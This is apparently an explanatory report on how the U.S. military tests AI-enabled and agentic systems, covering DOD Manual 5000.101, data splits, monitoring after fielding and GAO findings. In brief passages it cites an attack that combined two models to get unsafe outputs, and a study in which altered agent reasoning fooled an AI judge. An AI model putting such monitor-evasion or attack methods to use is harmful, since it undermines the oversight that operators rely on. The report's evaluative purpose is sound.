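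To show how the stability assumption fails, the paper describes a system that maintains a picture of nearby ships and aircraft for a naval task group. When one watch officer relieves another, the system hands over its observations and its own inferences without separating the two. Those inferences affect what it does next, but they did not exist when the testers examined it. Because nobody has installed new software, the usual procedure does not prompt a new test. Erasing the memory at every change of watch would restore the tested condition but also remove the continuity the officers wanted.

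A planning system that divides its work among three AI agents illustrates composability. One agent plans supplies, another strikes and the third intelligence collection. Each produces a sound plan, but the three plans assume different timelines and positions for the same forces, a conflict that testing each agent alone cannot reveal. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. The attacker was deliberately misusing the models, so the figure does not transfer to a planning system, but the experiment shows that separate safety scores do not guarantee that the combination is safe.

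Supervisability fails when recommendations arrive faster than an officer can judge them. In the paper's example, a system continuously proposes new assignments, and the officer has the least time to review them when the battle is busiest. A high approval rate could mean that the recommendations are good or that the officer has stopped checking. Something like this may already happen with Maven. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews a book by the journalist Katrina Manson in which one officer describes agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The quotation doesn't show whether those decisions were wrong. Testers could learn more by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many the officers reject.

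Tests with human operators are necessarily small. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that most systems would get tens of participants at best. If 30 officers were each shown one planted error and all caught it, the testers could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 9.5 percent of such officers would miss it. But testing without operators can rank systems wrongly. Suppose one algorithm is right 95 percent of the time and its operators catch 20 percent of its errors, while another is right 90 percent of the time and its operators catch 80 percent. If the operators never overrule a correct answer, errors remain in 4 percent of cases with the first system and 2 percent with the second.

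### How strong the evidence is

Richard and colleagues conclude that agentic systems weaken all eight assumptions. They say they inferred this from the properties of the systems and descriptions of the methods, without running their own tests. Most of the relevant literature predates the deployment of agentic systems. Classified programs may have addressed some of the gaps, and public documents tend to omit how experienced testers informally adapt. The researchers drew their interviewees from their personal contacts.

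If a system's memory affects its behavior and that memory has changed, testers can conclude without an experiment that earlier test results describe a different system. But only measurement can show whether the change raises the failure rate from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, which could be acceptable in many jobs, or to 20 percent.

Human staffs also fit several of these assumptions poorly, because they remember earlier operations, reinterpret orders and produce different plans from the same information. Armed forces manage this by training staffs, limiting their authority and continuing to monitor their work, so an AI system that does not meet the assumptions may still be usable. But a single acceptance test is then weaker evidence of how the system will perform. Helmer and colleagues similarly hold that the goals of testing are largely the same for AI as for older systems, although some methods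 must change. They expect testing to recur whenever the setting changes, perhaps quickly and in the theater of war.

### Narrower claims that testers could support

Richard and colleagues propose making narrower claims about an agentic system instead of claiming that it is safe or reliable in general. They think testers could support these narrower claims once the necessary methods mature.

One assumption is that the system is fit for a bounded mission. Developers of automated cars specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car is meant to operate, then test it in samples of those conditions. A military version might permit an AI system to recommend supply routes within one region, using named data sources, while a human officer issues the orders. These limits define the conditions testers need to sample. The approach works less well against an enemy who can interfere with the data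 or force a change of mission. Richard and colleagues also acknowledge that the conditions of command and control are harder to specify than those of driving.

Testers could also judge the steps a system takes to reach its final answer. A supply plan might look fine even though the system consulted a forbidden database or ignored a warning. Reading every step is slow, so developers increasingly use another AI model as the judge, but the judge needs testing too. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues therefore consider such judges better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certifying a system.

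For critical actions, engineers can write rules that a separate program enforces. The program might block any order from the AI system to move a unit unless an officer has authorized it. Testers can then focus on whether the program blocks every unauthorized order, which is a much narrower question than whether the AI system always plans well. Such a rule cannot ensure that an authorized order is wise, and an instruction like "support the commander's intent" is too vague to enforce this way.

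The remaining proposal is to measure how much the system varies from run to run and claim only that its behavior stays within stated limits. After fielding, operators could keep a frozen copy of the tested version, run it on a sample of the working system's inputs, and compare the results. A growing difference would show that the working system had moved away from its tested behavior, but not which version was right, since the working system may have learned something useful. Richard and colleagues would therefore give test evidence an expiry date or condition and make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They leave supervisability for later research because testing it requires methods for studying people that their review did not cover.

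### General benchmarks and bounded missions

Developers often evaluate general-purpose models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks meant to indicate broad ability. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that benchmark scores cannot support claims about a defense system without requirements for its particular application. It gives the example of aviation, where regulators approve each aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no general test for all vehicles. By the same reasoning, a model's success at puzzles is poor evidence that it can identify targets or help direct a battle.

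This is an extreme case of unsampled conditions, because a general benchmark may include almost none of the situations in which the military will use the model. A good average score can also hide a weakness that matters for a particular use, such as poor performance in one language. According to the paper, general-purpose models have performed poorly in Arabic, yet Israeli forces used them to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza.

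Testers can give a general-purpose model a bounded mission by fixing its role, tools and data sources, then test that arrangement against the job's requirements. This approach is consistent with the paper's main point about requirements, but not with any suggestion that general training rules a model out for a specific military use. Whether engineers can keep the model within those limits is still in dispute. The paper argues that training for general tasks adds ways to fail, and a model with a narrow assignment still has all its other abilities. Blocking unauthorized actions reduces that risk, but the model can still give bad advice within its permitted role.

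The reply is persuasive for tasks like summarizing supply reports, where testers can list the inputs and check the answers, but much less so for planning a campaign, where the situation keeps changing and experts may disagree about the right plan. In either case, benchmarks are useful for ruling models out. A model that fails a general test of reading Arabic should not translate intercepts, but one that passes still needs to be tested on real intercepts, which contain slang and background noise.

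Requirements also have to include a tolerable failure rate, and testing alone may not be able to show that a system meets a strict one. The paper reproduces a standard scale for safety functions whose top level allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take 29,956 independent trials without a failure. Testers might be able to run that many trials on software in a simulator, if they can justify the simulator's realism, but they could not run that many with a few dozen officers.

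## What the Pentagon's AI testing rules require and leave out

The Pentagon already has binding rules for some of these problems. *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on December 9, 2024, and covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers judge effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality, as they would for any weapon. Most of the new rules concern the data behind an AI model and what happens to the model after it reaches the troops.

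### Four sets of data

Suppose the maker of the armored carrier builds the marking software for the gunner's sight using 100,000 images of military vehicles, each labeled friendly or hostile. This is supervised learning, in which training adjusts a model until its answers match the labels people have attached to examples. The manual divides the data for such a system into four sets.

| Dataset | Use | Does the developer see it? |
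|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it. Testers may not use it to judge operational performance. | Yes |
| Validation | Developers check how well the model is learning and adjust its settings. | Yes |
| Test | Developers and testers measure what the finished model can and cannot do. | Yes |
| Independent test | Testers measure performance on examples that are new to both the model and its developer. | No |

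"Validation" here has its machine-learning meaning, a step in building the model. It doesn't show that the carrier serves its purpose in battle.

The maker might use 80,000 images for training and 10,000 each for validation and test. The Army's operational test agency would then assemble its own set of perhaps 3,000 images, none of which appears in the maker's data. The manual requires this set to represent operational conditions, allow for faulty inputs, and mix familiar kinds of examples with new ones, such as vehicles under netting or a view through a cracked lens.

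A developer who can see the test images may fit the software to them without meaning to cheat. Suppose the developer builds 20 versions, each of which would be right 90 percent of the time in service, and scores them all on the same 400 images. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best one will score about 92.8 percent on average, and the developer will submit that one. On images not used to choose it, it will score about 90 percent. Real versions of one model tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the inflation, but a developer who studies the failures and retrains on similar images can increase it again.

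The ban on shared examples still allows near-duplicates, such as consecutive frames of a video, so the Army would do better to separate the data by vehicle, place and day. Withholding images also becomes less effective over time, because the developer learns a little each time testers report a score on them. The manual suggests enlarging the independent set over time but puts no limit on reusing it. One passage also appears to use the wrong term. It tells test agencies to withhold the "test datasets", which is the manual's name for the data they share with developers, but presumably means the independent set.

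### The model, the carrier and the crew

The manual requires testers to examine the model itself but makes the methods optional. They may test the model as a standalone component, track its bias and stability, and expose it to attack. They must also account for randomness in training, which can produce a different model from the same data each time.

The test strategy must include accuracy, precision and recall. Suppose testers show the software 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are hostile. It marks 110 as hostile, and 80 of those actually are. Its accuracy, the share of all its answers that are correct, is 95 percent. Its precision, the share of hostile marks that are correct, is about 73 percent. Its recall, the share of hostile vehicles that it finds, is 80 percent. Accuracy overstates the software's performance here because most of the vehicles are friendly, so software that never marked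 anything as hostile would still score 90 percent. The software also wrongly marks 30 of the 900 friendly vehicles as hostile. That is one in 30, far more than the one in 200 that the maker might claim in an assurance case.

Once the model is part of the carrier, the listed tests become mandatory. Engineers may have to compress the model to fit the carrier's small computer, which can make it less accurate, so the manual tells testers to consider this. Testers must also study how the model works with other components and what happens when it makes a mistake. For example, a correct mark that appears two seconds late may be useless to the gunner. Live fire testing has to include attacks on the AI, such as corrupting its data, feeding it misleading inputs and querying it to extract information.

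It makes sense to be stricter about the whole system than about the model. CNAS warns that a module's technical scores may not correlate with operational performance, so a developer could improve the model's scores without helping the crew.

Testers must also find out whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for, and whether users notice and react to unexpected behavior. For the carrier, testers could send the crew into fog without warning. Testers must evaluate "the existence of confidence" between user and system, which is a weaker standard than justified confidence. To test for justified confidence, they could check whether gunners rely on the marks more in conditions where the marks are more often right.

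The manual sets no minimum number of soldiers, images or trials, and leaves each test agency to define an adequate test. An agency might, for example, measure how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they resemble the real environment. This flexibility suits a manual that covers systems from drones to decision aids, but the manual does not supply the common metrics that NSCAI found lacking.

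### Testing after fielding

Testing continues after the Army fields the carrier. The program manager must write a plan that includes the criteria for further operational and live fire testing, and the test strategy must include a plan for monitoring the system. Test plans must explain when and how often developers train the model. They must also identify the required regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work. The manual also requires testers to support timely detection of changes in the incoming data, along with safeguards such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version.

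Suppose the carrier moves to a snowy region and gunners begin to overrule twice as many marks as before. If the program manager has set the trigger at a 50 percent increase, the Army tells gunners to ignore the marks while the maker retrains the software on images of snow. The test agency then runs its regression tests and tries the new version on fresh withheld images. If the trigger is a 200 percent increase, the Army takes none of these steps.

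The manual requires a threshold that triggers new tests but lets the program manager, whose budget would pay for those tests, set it. DOT&E could object to a lax threshold, but only for programs on its shortened oversight list.

### What the manual excludes

DOT&E wrote the manual mainly for supervised learning, which it considered the most mature area for test procedures. The manual excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards through trial and error), and "other advanced types of AI". DOT&E promised to update it when test procedures for these mature, but gave no date. The published text still carries its original date and records no changes, so the exclusions appear to stand after nearly two years.

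This omission has technical reasons. The four datasets suit systems trained on labeled examples with right answers. A system that learns by acting generates its own experience, so testers may have no fixed training set to compare with a withheld one. A supply plan from a generative model has no single correct label, and a developer that trained its model on much of the internet may be unable to show which documents the training data included.

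Much of the rest would also apply to generative AI, since crew trials, monitoring and the ability to revert to an earlier version are useful whatever kind of learning produced the model. The manual even tells testers to plan for "hallucinations", generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, although these are mainly a problem in the generative systems it excludes. DOT&E could have applied these parts to generative systems and left the dataset rules for later.

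Despite the exclusion, a weapon that contains a generative model is still subject to the testing statutes and the department's general instruction on operational testing. But the program office has no binding procedure written for that kind of AI.

Generative AI has spread widely through the department. The Pentagon's generative AI portal had almost 1.7 million users as of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The portal offered Google's Gemini, and in August the department added Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Much of this use is probably office work, for which a combat test would make little sense. The gap matters more if generative models drive the AI agents that propose military plans.

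### Guidance outside the manual

The Defense Department's instructions and manuals set out what it requires, and its guidebooks explain how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a department information center. Test guidance is generally not binding, as GAO notes, so a busy program office can skip the guidebooks.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) covers the stage when engineers can still change the design. A second guidebook, from September 2025, covers autonomous systems and the policies their testers must follow, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons and the instructions on simulation and cybersecurity. Neither guidebook can give testers a settled method, because the methods and tools for assessing AI are still emerging, as the department acknowledges on its page *Developmental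 Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

In 2024, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI, published a framework for test strategies, along with related guidance. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, found that these documents supply details missing from the core policies. The documents cover performance criteria for systems whose behavior varies at random and ways to map the conditions in which a system works. Using this guidance, the carrier's program office might require the software to find 90 percent of hostile vehicles in clear weather and set a separate figure for snow.

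Lugo and Davis examined the software acquisition pathway, the department's main route for buying software. They invented an AI program that recommends targets from images, radar and intercepted signals, and an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights. They followed both through the planning phase and rated the guidance on five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. Existing guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner. For the targeting program, only the guidance on testing was explicit, and only when the CDAO documents were included. Guidance on data, cybersecurity and traceability, management after fielding, and human oversight was partial. Lugo and Davis warn that a program office might therefore treat a major change to a model as a routine software update.

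A single analyst assigned the ratings, and both programs were hypothetical. A bigger problem is that Lugo and Davis's list of the policies they found as of November 2025 omits both DOD Manual 5000.101 and the 2024 instruction on operational testing. The list includes a 2020 instruction, but according to GAO, the 2024 instruction superseded the older one's material on operational testing.

Leaving out the manual makes the binding rules look less extensive than they are. The manual requires programs to document their datasets, track versions of data and models, and set criteria for retesting. These rules partly fill the gaps that Lugo and Davis found in data, traceability and management after fielding. Their complaint about missing thresholds still holds, because the manual doesn't suggest values for the retesting criteria. A program office might also overlook the manual, given that an author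 with direct experience of defense acquisition left it out.

### The push for speed

In its December 2025 audit, which called for earlier, more iterative testing, GAO found that the department's test policies did not consistently reflect leading commercial practices. The policies for software and urgent purchases came closest, while those for major programs and the middle tier fell furthest short. GAO also reviewed eight weapons programs and found no evidence that they had adopted the practices. The audit covered weapons testing in general, but an armored carrier with AI software would probably go through one of the slower routes.

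The best argument for changing the system is that it is slow. GAO found in June 2025 that the expected time for major programs to deliver an initial capability averaged about 12 years, up from 10 years in 2019. Recognition software designed at the start of such a program would be obsolete before a gunner used it. Some of the delay comes from testing practice. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers historically did not share findings until they had signed their reports, so faults they had already found went unreported until then. CNAS says the department should adapt its test safety rules to uncrewed systems, whose failures pose a different risk to human life.

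Defense Secretary Hegseth has pressed for speed in two documents. In November 2025 he ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. His AI strategy of January 2026 called for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing and set new timelines for AI development, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. The strategy also directed the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and to measure how new AI capabilities affect the mission. The measurement directive could help testers because it requires evidence of results in use.

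GAO disputes that testing is the main cause of delay. It calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" for programs that began with unrealistic plans. If the carrier's transmission would fail in a field trial, canceling the trial would shorten the planned schedule but leave the Army with a bad transmission.

Both sides want soldiers to have working systems soon, but they disagree partly about which tests to shorten. A test agency can run new marking software on 3,000 withheld images overnight, but it may need weeks to install the same software in a carrier and try it with crews in bad weather. Automation can therefore speed up tests of the model much more than tests of the whole system. A tight deadline would create the most pressure to shorten the crew trials, which are the tests most likely to reveal that gunners accept wrong marks.

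The law also protects some of these requirements more than others. The Secretary cannot simply drop the operational test that Congress requires of major programs. But the requirements for a withheld dataset, retesting criteria and a monitoring plan come from a departmental manual, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress. Under the manual, DOT&E can also approve exceptions for programs on its oversight list.

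### The office for responsible AI

"Responsible AI" is what the department calls its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department has always presented it as a way to speed adoption, reasoning that troops will use systems they trust. The manual brings this approach into testing by requiring operational testers to consider whether a system is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It refers them to a toolkit managed by the CDAO for specifics.

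The CDAO has had few people for this work. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), which draws on GAO's October findings. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished. The working group meant to coordinate the effort did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. GAO reports that the department also moved the CDAO under the research and engineering chief in August 2025. The office had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary.

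GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. Eisner (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the projects included weapons to recognize targets and defeat camouflage. Seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any. EconoTimes reports that four had not identified operational risks, and that four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI.

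GAO cautioned that the 10 projects cannot represent the 378 that the department had counted by February 2026. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the January strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused these answers. It is also unclear how many of the 10 projects fell under the testing manual, which requires a monitoring plan. If the three uncertain respondents worked on systems that the manual covers, they did not know about a requirement that had been in force for at least six months. The department agreed to give the working group a charter and to address the division's staffing, but GAO still lists both recommendations as open.
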